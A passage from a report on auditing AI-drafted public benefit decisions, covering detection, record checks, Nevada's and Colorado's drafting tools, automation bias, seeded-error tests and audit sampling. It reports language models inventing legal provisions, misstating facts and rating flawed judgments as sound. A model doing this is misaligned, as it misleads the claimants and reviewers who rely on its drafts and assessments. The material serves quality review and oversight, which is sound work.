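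Even the 1,800 correct flags show only that AI wrote the decision, not that nobody checked it. Staff writers may have drafted thousands of the 98,000 human-written decisions for adjudicators who signed them unread, and a perfect AI detector would flag none of these. A flag is most useful where the agency forbids its adjudicators to write with AI, as Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board says it does. Even there, it justifies little more than looking at the file and questioning the adjudicator.

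Estimating the machine-written share of a whole collection is easier than classifying single documents. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences that officials wrote before language models were available, and in 21 of every 1,000 sentences that a model writes about similar cases. If it now appears in 3 of every 1,000, the share of machine-written sentences is about (3 − 1)/(21 − 1), or 10 per cent. An estimate based on one word would be unreliable, so researchers combine many words.

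Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) that language models had written or substantially altered between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text in reviews of papers submitted to AI conferences. An agency could apply the same method by comparing its decisions with its own older ones and with drafts a model writes from old files.

The estimated share of model-written text would not show whether a model wrote one decision in ten or a tenth of every decision. It could also rise because officials had picked up words that models often use, or because somebody had used a model to rewrite a template. It is still useful for comparing offices. If the estimated share in one office jumped from almost nothing to 20 per cent in the month that its output doubled, a quality reviewer could visit that office first, without accusing anybody on the basis of a word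 count.

### Comparing the decision with the file

None of these methods would have reliably caught the wrong job duties in Kémy Adé's refusal, which only a record check could find.

A program can do part of a record check. It divides the decision into separate factual statements, finds the document in the file that should support each one, and compares the two. It marks each statement as supported, contradicted or missing from the file, and gives the page. In Ms Lund's case, it would compare "28 hours a week" in the refusal with 38 in her diary and report a contradiction. The auditor can open the page and confirm the result in a few seconds.

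Language models are already good at picking out simple facts. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested this for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, a tribunal that decides disputes over public contracts. They asked models for details such as the appeal date, the fee paid and the number of parties who had joined. GPT-4.1 was right about 98 per cent of the time on 101 cases that a researcher had checked by hand.

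That is less reassuring for a whole decision than for one fact. If each decision contains 20 facts and the program misreads 2 per cent of them independently, it will make at least one mistake in about a third of decisions. The Polish team notes that real cases are also harder because the facts are scattered through a collection of documents. A benefits file may also contain bad scans, handwriting and two versions of the same form. A person has to check the contradictions the program reports before anyone relies on them.

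A confirmed contradiction is good evidence that the decision is wrong, and some contradictions would be unlikely if anyone had checked. If the refusal gives Ms Lund's weekly hours as 28 and the first page of her diary gives the total as 38 in large print, the adjudicator either did not look or looked very carelessly. But if the diary has six pages and no total, the adjudicator may have added up the hours and made a mistake.

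Like any record check, the program misses what the decision leaves out. An auditor can partly make up for this by listing the documents in the file and checking which ones the decision never deals with. This would have turned up the 100 pages from KMG's supplier, but it would also produce many false leads, because adjudicators need not mention every payslip. The list is more manageable if it covers only documents the claimant sent in that point to the opposite result, but deciding which ones do requires judgement.

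### Language models as auditors

If an agency gives that judgement to a language model as well, the auditor has to verify the model's reasons in addition to the adjudicator's. Agencies will be tempted to do this because a model can read a decision and its file in less than a minute and write a paragraph on whether the reasons are sound.

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026), who works at the personnel software company Workday, examined how consistent such reasons are. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements about fictional employees. The same models then judged whether each text followed its instructions, such as staying within a word limit. Each model judged each text 90 times, with the settings that should make its answers most repeatable.

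Across repeated runs, the verdicts agreed more than 99 per cent of the time, but the reasons often differed. When a model judged whether a review had 200 words or fewer, it would give the same verdict but report different word counts, such as 185 in one run and 192 in another. On average, the most common count appeared in only about 19 per cent of runs. Reasons for judgements about style were consistent between 35 and 83 per cent of the time. Reasons were much more consistent, usually above 90 per cent, when the model only had to find a particular item in the text, such as an employee's listed skills.

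Shergadwala measured consistency, not correctness, so the study doesn't show how many of the verdicts were wrong. The texts were not legal decisions, and the models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, are now old. Still, the result gives auditors reason not to treat a model's repeated verdict as confirmation. If five runs of a model on Ms Lund's refusal all return "supported by the file" but each cites a different page, the model probably never found the support.

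He advises using ordinary code for anything with an exact answer and keeping language models for questions of meaning. In a record check, code can add up the hours, compare the dates and search for quoted words. The model can then judge whether a medical report contradicts a finding about the claimant's mobility. It should quote the sentence it relies on, so the code can confirm that the sentence is in the report. Verma's findings suggest this last step would catch many invented justifications.

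A model can also be consistent and badly wrong, as the Polish researchers discovered when they entered three models in the Chamber's 2025 entrance exam. In the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment from a description of a dispute. They need 50 points out of 100 and must not make any fundamental error. The models could search earlier rulings and legal commentary, which the human candidates could not. The official examiners marked the results, and the team then gave the same judgments to GPT-4o, with the marking criteria and a correct analysis of the case:

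| Model that wrote the judgment | Examiners' mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The examiners gave all three judgments zero for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each 28 out of 30. The judgments cited provisions that did not exist or did not apply, and GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that the case did not raise. GPT-4o also barely distinguished the best judgment from one that the examiners thought should be disqualified, so an agency that used its scores for quality review would have reported all three decisions as good.

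The comparison used a single exam question with three answers, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably write better judgments and might mark them more strictly. An agency can find out by repeating the comparison on its own decisions, for example by having experienced reviewers mark 200 of them without seeing the model's marks. The sample could include some decisions that look polished but contain serious errors, because a model seems most likely to pass those.

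Polished writing can also mislead people. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments at first seemed legally valid even to the examiners, and that GPT-4.1's was almost indistinguishable from a professional's work. The examiners found the errors when they read more closely, but they had only three judgments to read.

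## Do officials who review drafts find the errors?

Unlike the Polish examiners, an official who reviews drafts for a living has a long queue of them, and she may be the only person who checks a draft before it determines someone's benefits.

In Nevada, a person who loses an unemployment claim can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) has hired Google to supply a system that drafts the ruling, and plans to have the referee check the draft. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the system works from the hearing transcript and the evidence, retrieves unemployment law and earlier appeals from a database, and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim.

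### Nevada's unemployment appeals

The department's main argument for the system was speed. In June 2024 its IT administrator, Carl Stanfield, said that a referee took three hours on average to review a hearing and write the ruling, while the system could produce a ruling within five minutes (*Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, The Nevada Independent).

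The state approved the contract that August and planned to launch within months, but the drafts weren't accurate enough. In March 2026 the department was still testing the system on old appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Some drafts had cited the wrong Nevada law, and the system had not gathered information from all the appeal documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said both problems had been fixed, but teaching the system to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought". The contract requires nine out of ten of the system's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, and the state wants a slightly higher rate.

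A referee must sign each ruling before it goes out. Sewell told Gizmodo in 2024 that if a referee disagrees with a draft, she revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy. A committee was to check for invented facts and bias, meeting weekly while Google tuned the system and quarterly after the launch. The investigations should help the department improve the system, but they cover only the errors that a referee notices. They may also make signing a doubtful draft easier than disputing it.

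It is unclear whether referees are using the system yet. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* described it as already in use in May 2025. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, claimed that the system had cut decision times by up to 75 per cent. Yet in March 2026 the launch was still supposed to be weeks away. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion piece in The Nevada Independent by the consultant Bryan Driscoll, treats the launch as having happened but gives no date.

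The backlog had already fallen from more than 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000 by September 2024, before the system's planned launch. Stanfield's statement to Route Fifty that the department had mostly caught up is therefore not evidence that the system works.

### How much time the savings leave for checking

The department has given several figures for how long a case takes with the system, and they leave very different amounts of time for checking:

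| DETR's figure | Total time per case | Time left for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes to draft, three to five to check (2025) | 5 to 7 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Five minutes to draft, 10 to 30 to check (2026) | 15 to 35 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |
| A 75 per cent cut in the three-hour average (2025) | 45 minutes | 40 minutes, after a five-minute draft |

These are the agency's estimates, not timings from live appeals. The middle row is the safest to use because it is the most recent and because a department spokesperson gave it specifically as the time review would add. On that estimate, an average ruling would take 15 to 35 minutes instead of three hours. A simple ruling that a referee can write in 10 or 15 minutes would take at least as long as before.

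Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents people in these appeals, told Gizmodo that the savings would come only "if the review is very cursory". That seems right for simple cases. But in a three-hour case, a referee could spend half an hour checking the draft and still save more than two hours, because she no longer has to write the ruling.

In half an hour, a referee can look up several statutes and compare the main dates and figures with the evidence, but she can't reread the transcript of a long hearing. Some hearings last five hours, which at 150 spoken words a minute makes a transcript of 45,000 words. If she reads 250 words a minute, she could read a sixth of it in that time. She doesn't have to read it all because she conducted the hearing, which gives her an advantage over an officer who knows an applicant only from paper. But her memory will be less help with a date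 in an exhibit or a section number that looks plausible.

Writing a ruling is also a way of checking it. A referee who starts from a blank page has to find the evidence for each sentence, and she may discover that it doesn't support the result she had in mind. If she is given a draft instead, she sees the conclusion before she has looked for the evidence.

Errors of fact are particularly important to catch at this stage because a court may be unable to overturn a ruling that rests on an invented fact. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact.

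If the system only just meets the accuracy standard in its contract, 1,000 of every 10,000 drafts will reach the wrong decision. If referees catch 700 of them, 300 people or employers will receive a wrong ruling. The safeguards DETR has described include no standard for how many errors referees should catch.

### The Colorado trial

Colorado has tested what happens when unemployment adjudicators work with lists of questions drafted by a language model. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends them questions before ruling on the claim. Many Colorado adjudicators keep their own questions in a spreadsheet, then copy and adapt them for each case.

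In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built for this task with the state's labour department. One language model suggested topics to ask about, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chose among the topics or added her own instructions, and another model drafted questions for her to edit. Both models were small enough to run on the department's own servers, which kept claimants' data inside the agency. The team trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples based on the work of the department's most experienced adjudicators.

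The team compared questionnaires written by adjudicators using the tool, by adjudicators working without it, and by the model alone. Only the first two groups formed a randomised experiment. Eight adjudicators produced 788 questionnaires on 200 old claims by people who had quit their jobs, and each claim went to two adjudicators with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator was randomly assigned to start with or without the tool and then alternated weekly, so differences between adjudicators could not alone explain the tool's effect.

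To score quality, the team showed pairs of questionnaires for the same claim to six of the department's quality reviewers and senior managers. The six did not know who or what had written each questionnaire, and chose the one they would rather send to a real person. They made 1,598 comparisons, some of which included the questionnaires the department had sent when it first handled the claims.

The tool saved four seconds per questionnaire on average. If it had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 80 per cent of the time. Questionnaires written with the tool were slightly longer, averaging 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, and reviewers liked them about as much as those written without it. The tool sped up some easy cases, but in harder ones the adjudicators spent the time they had saved on editing.

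All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, and half believed it saved time. This is a good reason not to rely on staff surveys, which made up much of the evidence from the Home Office pilots.

The tool also looked good in comparison with the department's past work. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited questionnaire to the one the department had sent in 54 per cent of 90 comparisons, and preferred the old one in 31 per cent. With so few comparisons, chance could explain the gap. But reviewers also preferred the questionnaires that the trial's adjudicators wrote without the tool to the old ones, by 56 per cent to 26. If the department had compared only the model's questionnaires with the old ones, it would have credited the software with an improvement that its staff could achieve unaided.

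Magesh and colleagues offer several explanations for this. Managers had helped select the eight adjudicators, so they may have been better than average. The adjudicators had no backlog to clear, and the trial's software put the relevant information on one screen. They may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

The adjudicators clearly read the drafts, since they left only 22 per cent unchanged, and the reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the model's unedited drafts. The researchers conclude there is little evidence that staff relied on the tool too much. That is fair for this task and these conditions, but the trial did not measure how many errors the adjudicators missed, because nobody had counted the errors in the drafts. A bad question also does less damage than a false finding, because a claimant can reply that a question makes no sense,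 while a ruling that misstates her evidence may end her claim.

Such a tool may help some adjudicators more than others. Two said that it often helped them find topics they would otherwise have missed. Reviewers rated these two adjudicators' questionnaires well below their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. Two people are too few to settle much, but an agency that has to train many new staff quickly would have reason to try the tool.

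### Automation bias

People who supervise machines sometimes accept the output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. In his opinion piece, Driscoll argues that Nevada's referees are bound to do this, and he calls the bias one of the best-documented findings in research on how people work with machines. The results of experiments with public officials are less uniform.

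*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a fictional personnel decision about school teachers. They received a prediction about the teachers and other information that contradicted it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and neither were the members of the public in the two earlier experiments.

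This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but it doesn't show that the civil servants checked the advice well, because a reviewer who trusts a staff writer's draft and a program's draft equally may trust both too much. The study was also done before agencies had language models to write their reasons, and its participants had to weigh one prediction against contrary information already in front of them. A referee, by contrast, has to find the false sentence among thirty in a draft, and the contrary information may be on page 40 of an exhibit.

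In one of the experiments with the public, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that recent news of a scandal over the Dutch tax authority's treatment of parents who claimed childcare benefits had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

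Some evidence from real cases is also encouraging. A child protection hotline in Pennsylvania gave its staff a computer-generated risk score for each report of suspected abuse, and a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had other information about the family and used it.

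Studies with language models are more worrying, although few involve officials. Magesh and colleagues cite an experiment in which software engineers who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. They also cite a study in which AI-written clinical notes were often better than doctors' notes but prone to factual errors.

The closest evidence on whether reviewers catch errors comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, along with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. They scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 per cent for the doctors who received sound advice. All 44 had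 taken a course on using AI, so telling reviewers to be careful is probably not enough.

These studies suggest that reviewers do best when they have their own information about a case before they see the machine's answer. The hotline staff had such information, as does a Nevada referee who has just heard the witnesses. An adjudicator who reads the draft before the file, or never reads the file, is much worse placed to find errors.

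### Do oversight rules make flawed tools acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. He says people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, because they struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad. The policies still make it easier to adopt a faulty tool, since an agency can answer any complaint about its accuracy by pointing to the human who has the final say. When an error gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

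If a tool drafts the wrong decision in one case out of ten, an agency would find it hard to defend sending the drafts straight to claimants. If the agency adds a human reviewer, it can call the drafts recommendations and comply with a rule that requires human review, even if the reviewer catches none of the errors.

Green doesn't propose removing the reviewer. He wants an agency to justify using the tool and to provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. Before the agency adopts the tool, the public should be able to examine that case, and a democratic body should approve it.

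Defenders of human review can argue that it is worth having even if it misses some errors. If 1,000 of 10,000 drafts are wrong and reviewers catch half, 500 people are spared a wrong decision. The fair test is again whether staff would have done better without the drafts. Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the US Labor Department, told Gizmodo that agencies should use such tools only once they have established that the tools are "as good as or better than a human".

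Nevada's experience also counts against the idea that oversight rules make agencies careless about their tools. DETR had promised from the start that a referee would review every ruling, yet it still delayed the system for well over a year because the drafts weren't accurate enough. However, the contract allows the tool to be wrong one time in ten, and the state would be very unlikely to accept that error rate without a referee to catch the mistakes.

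Green seems right that a rule requiring review is worth little if nobody has to show that the review works, though his critics are right that some reviewers catch a good share of the errors. How many errors reviewers catch in a particular office depends on its staff, their workload and the drafts they receive, so the office has to measure it.

### Review times and edit counts

The easiest measure to collect is the time between opening a draft and signing it, which most case-management software can record. A very short time can show that the official could not have checked the draft properly. At 250 words a minute, reading a 1,500-word ruling takes six minutes, not counting any time spent on the evidence. A referee who signs it after three minutes has not read all of it with care. Stanfield's lower estimate of three minutes would be enough to read 750 words.

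A longer review time is much weaker evidence about any one case, so comparing many cases is more informative. If an adjudicator takes about 20 minutes on 10-page files and 50 minutes on 100-page files, she is probably reading at least part of the files. If she takes eight minutes on either, she is probably reading only the drafts.

A program can also easily measure how much of the text reviewers changed by comparing the draft with the signed version, as the Colorado researchers did. An agency should have quality reviewers compare drafts and final versions as well, without knowing which is which, because a good draft needs no edits and a careless reviewer can make trivial ones. In Colorado, this comparison showed that the edits improved the drafts.

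Even an accurate count of corrections leaves out the errors that nobody noticed. If adjudicators correct 350 errors in a month, they may have caught nearly all of 360 errors or only a tenth of 3,500.

### Seeded errors

An agency can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by putting known mistakes, called seeded errors, into test drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. Programmers have used the same idea since the 1970s to estimate how many bugs remain in their software.

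Suppose the agency seeds 200 errors and reviewers catch 140, or 70 per cent. Over the same period they correct 350 real errors. If real errors are as hard to spot as seeded ones, reviewers caught about 70 per cent of those too. The drafts therefore contained about 500 real errors (350 ÷ 0.7), and reviewers missed about 150.

The estimate has a margin of error because reviewers might, by chance, have caught more or fewer errors than usual that month. With 200 seeded errors, reviewers could plausibly have missed about 100 to 200 real errors. With only 20 seeded errors, of which reviewers caught 14, the range is about 60 to nearly 400.

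A larger risk is that the seeded errors are too easy. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of them but only half of the real ones, the drafts contained 700 real errors and 350 escaped, more than twice the number estimated. People who invent mistakes for a test tend to invent obvious ones, such as a claimant aged 208. It is better to copy real mistakes in the system's drafts that quality reviewers or courts later found. Nevada could reuse the wrong statutes and overlooked documents from its own tests.

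The agency should also estimate each kind of error separately, because an invented judgment is much easier to catch than a wrong figure from the file. Suppose the same 200 seeded errors and 350 corrections divide up like this:

| | Seeded | Caught | Real errors corrected | Estimated real errors | Estimated to have escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authorities | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
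| Wrong facts | 100 | 50 | 260 | 520 | 260 |
| Total | 200 | 140 | 350 | 620 | 270 |

The reviewers still catch 140 of the 200 seeded errors, but the estimate of what escaped rises from 150 to 270 because most of the real errors are the kind they often miss. The agency can also act on the breakdown by using software for most of the search for invented authorities, which would leave the reviewers more time for the file.

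Omissions need their own category of seeded error. To create one, the agency can remove a favourable medical report from the draft's account of the evidence but leave the report in the file. Only a reviewer who reads the file will notice the omission, so this is probably the best test of whether reviewers read the file.

Some test drafts should contain no seeded errors, because a reviewer who distrusts everything might catch every seeded error but also "correct" many statements that were right. For the same reason, someone has to confirm that the 350 corrections fixed real errors before the agency uses them in the calculation.

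The method works better for an office than for an individual. An adjudicator who catches seven out of ten seeded errors might have a true detection rate between about 40 and 90 per cent, so a ranking of staff based on such a test would mostly reflect chance. Decisional independence is less of an obstacle if the errors concern questions with a definite answer, such as whose payslip is in the file.

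### Testing reviewers without harming claimants

An agency should not put false statements into the drafts of live cases, because somebody will eventually forget to remove one before the letter goes out. Even if nobody forgets, an adjudicator who has read that a claimant was dismissed for theft may still think worse of him after she learns that the statement was a test.

Testing reviewers on closed cases is much safer than testing them on live ones. The agency copies the file of a closed case, changes the names and produces a new draft with a deliberate error. An adjudicator reviews the draft as usual, but the software prevents it from being issued. Nevada and Colorado both used old cases for their tests, so they already have most of what they would need to do this.

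People may work more carefully in a test, as the Colorado adjudicators perhaps did, so a special testing day would probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch on an ordinary day with a backlog.

The agency can reduce this effect by mixing the test cases into the normal queue. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage and tell the screener immediately afterwards. Adjudicators should know that the queue contains some test cases, but not which ones. The agency would have to make sure the case number works in its other systems and update the old dates consistently, since a claim from 2023 would reveal the test. After the adjudicator signs, the software can show her that the case was a test and what she missed.

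Real claimants would wait slightly longer, because test cases take up staff time. If each takes half an hour, 200 cases would take 100 hours, or one hour for each of 100 adjudicators. An agency with a severe backlog could spread the cases over several months.

Nevada could also use seeded errors to decide how long a review should take. It could ask its referees to spend about 10 minutes on each test draft in some weeks and 30 minutes in others, alternating as the adjudicators did in Colorado. They might, for example, catch 50 per cent of the seeded errors in 10 minutes and 85 per cent in 30. At those rates, if 10,000 real drafts contained 1,000 wrong decisions, the longer reviews would stop 350 more of them and take about 3,300 extra hours. That is roughly nine and a half hours of a referee's time for each wrong decision prevented, which the state could compare with the cost of improving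 the drafts.

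## How many decisions to re-examine, and which ones

Seeded errors measure how well adjudicators check test drafts. An agency has to reopen the files to find out what is wrong with decisions it has already issued, and it can't do that for every case. For example, an agency might decide 100,000 carer's allowance claims a year with 200 adjudicators, who decide 500 each. If a reviewer needs half an hour to compare a decision with its file, re-examining every decision would take 50,000 hours, or about thirty people working full time for a year.

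Suppose the reviewers call a decision bad if the file contradicts an important factual claim in it. The share of bad decisions is only indirect evidence of how often adjudicators check, but it measures the harm that checking should have prevented.

### Finding one bad decision, or estimating how many

The agency may only want to know whether it has a problem at all. If a share *p* of its decisions are bad, *n* decisions picked at random will all be sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad decision, that probability has to be 0.05 or less, so

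*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If 1 per cent of decisions are bad, the agency needs 299 cases, or about 150 hours of work. If only 0.1 per cent are bad, it needs 2,995, which would occupy one reviewer for most of a year. The size of the agency makes almost no difference. A department with a million decisions would also need 299 cases if 1 per cent were bad.

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every bad decision they open. If they miss one in five, the agency needs to re-examine 373 decisions instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding a bad one when 1 per cent are bad. If all 299 decisions turn out to be sound, the agency can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its decisions are bad, but that could still mean several hundred bad decisions a year.

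One bad decision may be reason enough to investigate, but the agency needs a rate to judge how serious the problem is. If reviewers find 50 bad decisions in a random 1,000, the observed rate *r* is 5 per cent. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly

*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

The interval here is 5 per cent plus or minus 1.4 points, or between about 3,600 and 6,400 bad decisions a year. If the agency drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true rate. To halve the margin, the agency would need to sample four times as many cases.

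If a manager spreads the 1,000 reviews evenly, five for each adjudicator, to look for people who make too many mistakes, the reviews will probably miss some of those people and cast suspicion on many others. Suppose Mr Berg gets 20 per cent of his decisions wrong. The chance that all five of his reviewed decisions are sound is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, so the review would miss him about a third of the time. If 20 adjudicators are like Mr Berg and the other 180 have an error rate of 3.3 per cent, reviewers will find at least one bad decision by about 13 of the 20 and about 28 of the 180.

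To estimate Mr Berg's rate to within five points, reviewers would have to read about 165 of his 500 decisions. Doing the same for everyone would take 33,000 reviews. A sample of 1,000 is large enough to measure the agency's overall rate well, but too small to rank its staff reliably.

### Three ways to choose

Suppose that 10,000 of the year's decisions rest on care diaries longer than five pages, which the drafting tool cuts short, as it did with Ms Lund's. Of these, 23 per cent are bad, compared with 3 per cent of the other 90,000, which gives the agency its overall rate of 5 per cent. It could spend its 1,000 reviews in any of these ways:

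| | Simple random | Stratified, half from each group | Risk-based, long diaries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-diary decisions reviewed | About 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Other decisions reviewed | About 900 | 500 | 0 |
| Bad decisions found | About 50 | About 130 | About 230 |
| Margin of error, long diaries | 8.2 points | 3.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Margin of error, whole agency | 1.4 points | 1.4 points | No estimate |

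A simple random sample is easy to explain and hard to manipulate, but Ho and colleagues point out in their 2021 report that reviewers may spend too much time on cases known to have few errors. Here, they would spend nine tenths of their time on such cases.

A stratified sample divides the decisions into groups and draws at random within each. The agency learns much more about long diaries this way and loses almost no precision in its overall estimate, but it has to weight each group's result by that group's share of all decisions. Half of the sample comes from the long-diary group, which makes up only a tenth of the decisions, so the unweighted rate of 130 bad decisions in 1,000, or 13 per cent, would be far too high. The correct estimate is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23, or 5 per cent.

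Stratifying helps only if someone already suspects which feature of a case matters. Ho and colleagues also warn that a chosen feature may pick out mostly one sex or ethnic group. If the people who keep long diaries are mostly women, women's claims will make up most of the extra reviews and most of the awards that the agency reopens.

Risk-based selection finds the most bad decisions per hour, so it helps the most claimants in the short run. But a supervisor who sees 230 bad decisions in 1,000 can't report an error rate for the agency, because nobody has looked at the other 90,000. Their error rate could be zero or 10 per cent, so the agency's total could be anywhere from 2,300 to 11,300 bad decisions. A model that learns from these reviews won't fix this, because if a new template starts misstating income in short-diary cases, none of the reviewed files will contain the mistake.

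### A random floor

An agency can review risky cases more often and still estimate the total number of bad decisions if it gives every decision at least a small chance of review and records that chance before drawing the sample. It then counts each bad decision in the sample as 1 divided by its chance of selection, a method that the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952.

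In the stratified sample above, each long-diary decision had a 1 in 20 chance of review and each of the others had a 1 in 180 chance. The 115 bad long-diary decisions therefore represent 115 × 20, or 2,300, and the 15 bad decisions among the others represent 15 × 180, or 2,700, which add up to the correct total of 5,000. The same arithmetic works if a program gives every decision its own risk score and chance of review.

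The floor can't be too low, however. If the agency spends only 50 of its 1,000 reviews on the 90,000 ordinary decisions, each bad decision found in that sample represents 1,800. More than a fifth of the time, reviewers would find no bad decisions and conclude that there was no problem, but if they found three, they would estimate 5,400. Cases that a manager adds by hand, perhaps after a complaint, should be counted separately because they have no known chance of selection.

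### The tax-audit experiment

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has traditionally used separate audits for measurement and enforcement. It audits a random sample of tax returns almost line by line to estimate how much tax people underreport, and for enforcement it selects returns that look suspicious. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

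The researchers had the results of the random audits of returns for 2006 to 2014 and treated those returns as the whole population of taxpayers. In each simulated year, a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, using a model that predicted how much an audit would change the tax owed. The program received the audit results a year late, because most real audits take that long. The researchers repeated the simulation on 20 different subsets of the data.

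Their method sorts returns into bands by predicted risk, picks a band at random with higher odds for riskier bands, and then picks a return at random within it. One setting controls how much the odds rise with risk, and another guarantees each band a minimum share. Since every return has a known chance of selection, the team could weight the results as Horvitz and Thompson did.

| How the program chose | Tax recovered | Bias in estimated underreporting | Spread between runs | Audits that found under $200 |
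|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, plus a small random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| By risk bands, with weighting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Choosing only the cases with the highest predictions recovered more than three times as much tax as random selection, but the model's estimates of underreporting were off by 16 per cent on average. Choosing a small share at random cut this error to about 6 per cent and cost little revenue. Using the risk bands removed nearly all of the bias, but the estimates varied much more from run to run.

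The third method does best when we combine bias and spread, with an estimate that typically missed by roughly 10 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the risk bands. Henderson and colleagues still consider such model-based estimates unacceptable for many public purposes because nothing guarantees that they are unbiased. Their concern is reasonable, since they could measure the bias only because the simulation contained the right answer for every return, which no agency has. A bias can also persist unnoticed for years, whereas random variation shrinks as the sample grows.

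Federal guidelines from 2018 called for unbiased estimates of improper payments with a margin of error of plus or minus three percentage points or better, although later guidelines gave agencies more discretion. With an error rate near 5 per cent, the carer's allowance agency could meet that margin by reviewing about 200 decisions. But the interval would run from 2 to 8 per cent, or from 2,000 to 8,000 bad decisions, and the two ends of that range would need very different responses.

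Random review is also easier to justify for benefit decisions than for tax returns, because a reviewer can reread Ms Lund's file without troubling her. More than half of the random tax audits found less than $200, so many people went through an intrusive examination for almost nothing.

However, the tax model ranked cases by money, and the more profitable methods selected people with higher incomes. A benefits agency that ranked cases this way would review its largest awards and neglect carers who wrongly received nothing. The agency should also check whom its model selects. According to the American Bar Foundation's *Modernizing Tax Administration with Predictive Algorithms*, earlier work by Jacob Goldin, one of Henderson's co-authors, and others found that older IRS selection systems disproportionately picked Black taxpayers, even when other audits would have uncovered more unreported tax.

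In *Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation*, the same group (Chugg, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) tried another way of keeping some randomness in the selection. They report estimates that are nearly unbiased and vary less, but these may not satisfy an agency whose rules require an unbiased figure.

### What happened at the IRS

The IRS began piloting a similar mixture with returns for 2019. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) describes how the IRS now uses AI models to help choose its research audits. One sample of 1,500 gives every return a chance of selection, and another of 2,500 concentrates on returns where an audit is likely to change the tax substantially.

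The IRS was shrinking the research programme at the same time. GAO puts the annual sample at about 45,000 returns for 2001, 12,500 to 14,200 for 2007 to 2014, and, more recently, around 4,000. That may be enough for a national estimate, but it makes estimates for small groups less reliable. The sample used to contain more than 2,500 returns that claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers, and the redesigned sample has had fewer than 500 a year.

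By August 2025 the IRS had documented most of how the models work. But according to GAO, it had paused work on a process for validating them because of competing priorities. Its plan for deciding whether to keep the new sampling method was also incomplete. The Treasury's tax inspector general (TIGTA) had covered the selection of ordinary audits in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (May 2025). In 2026 it found that four of five AI systems that help select cases had no records of data-quality tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Staff said they had done the tests.

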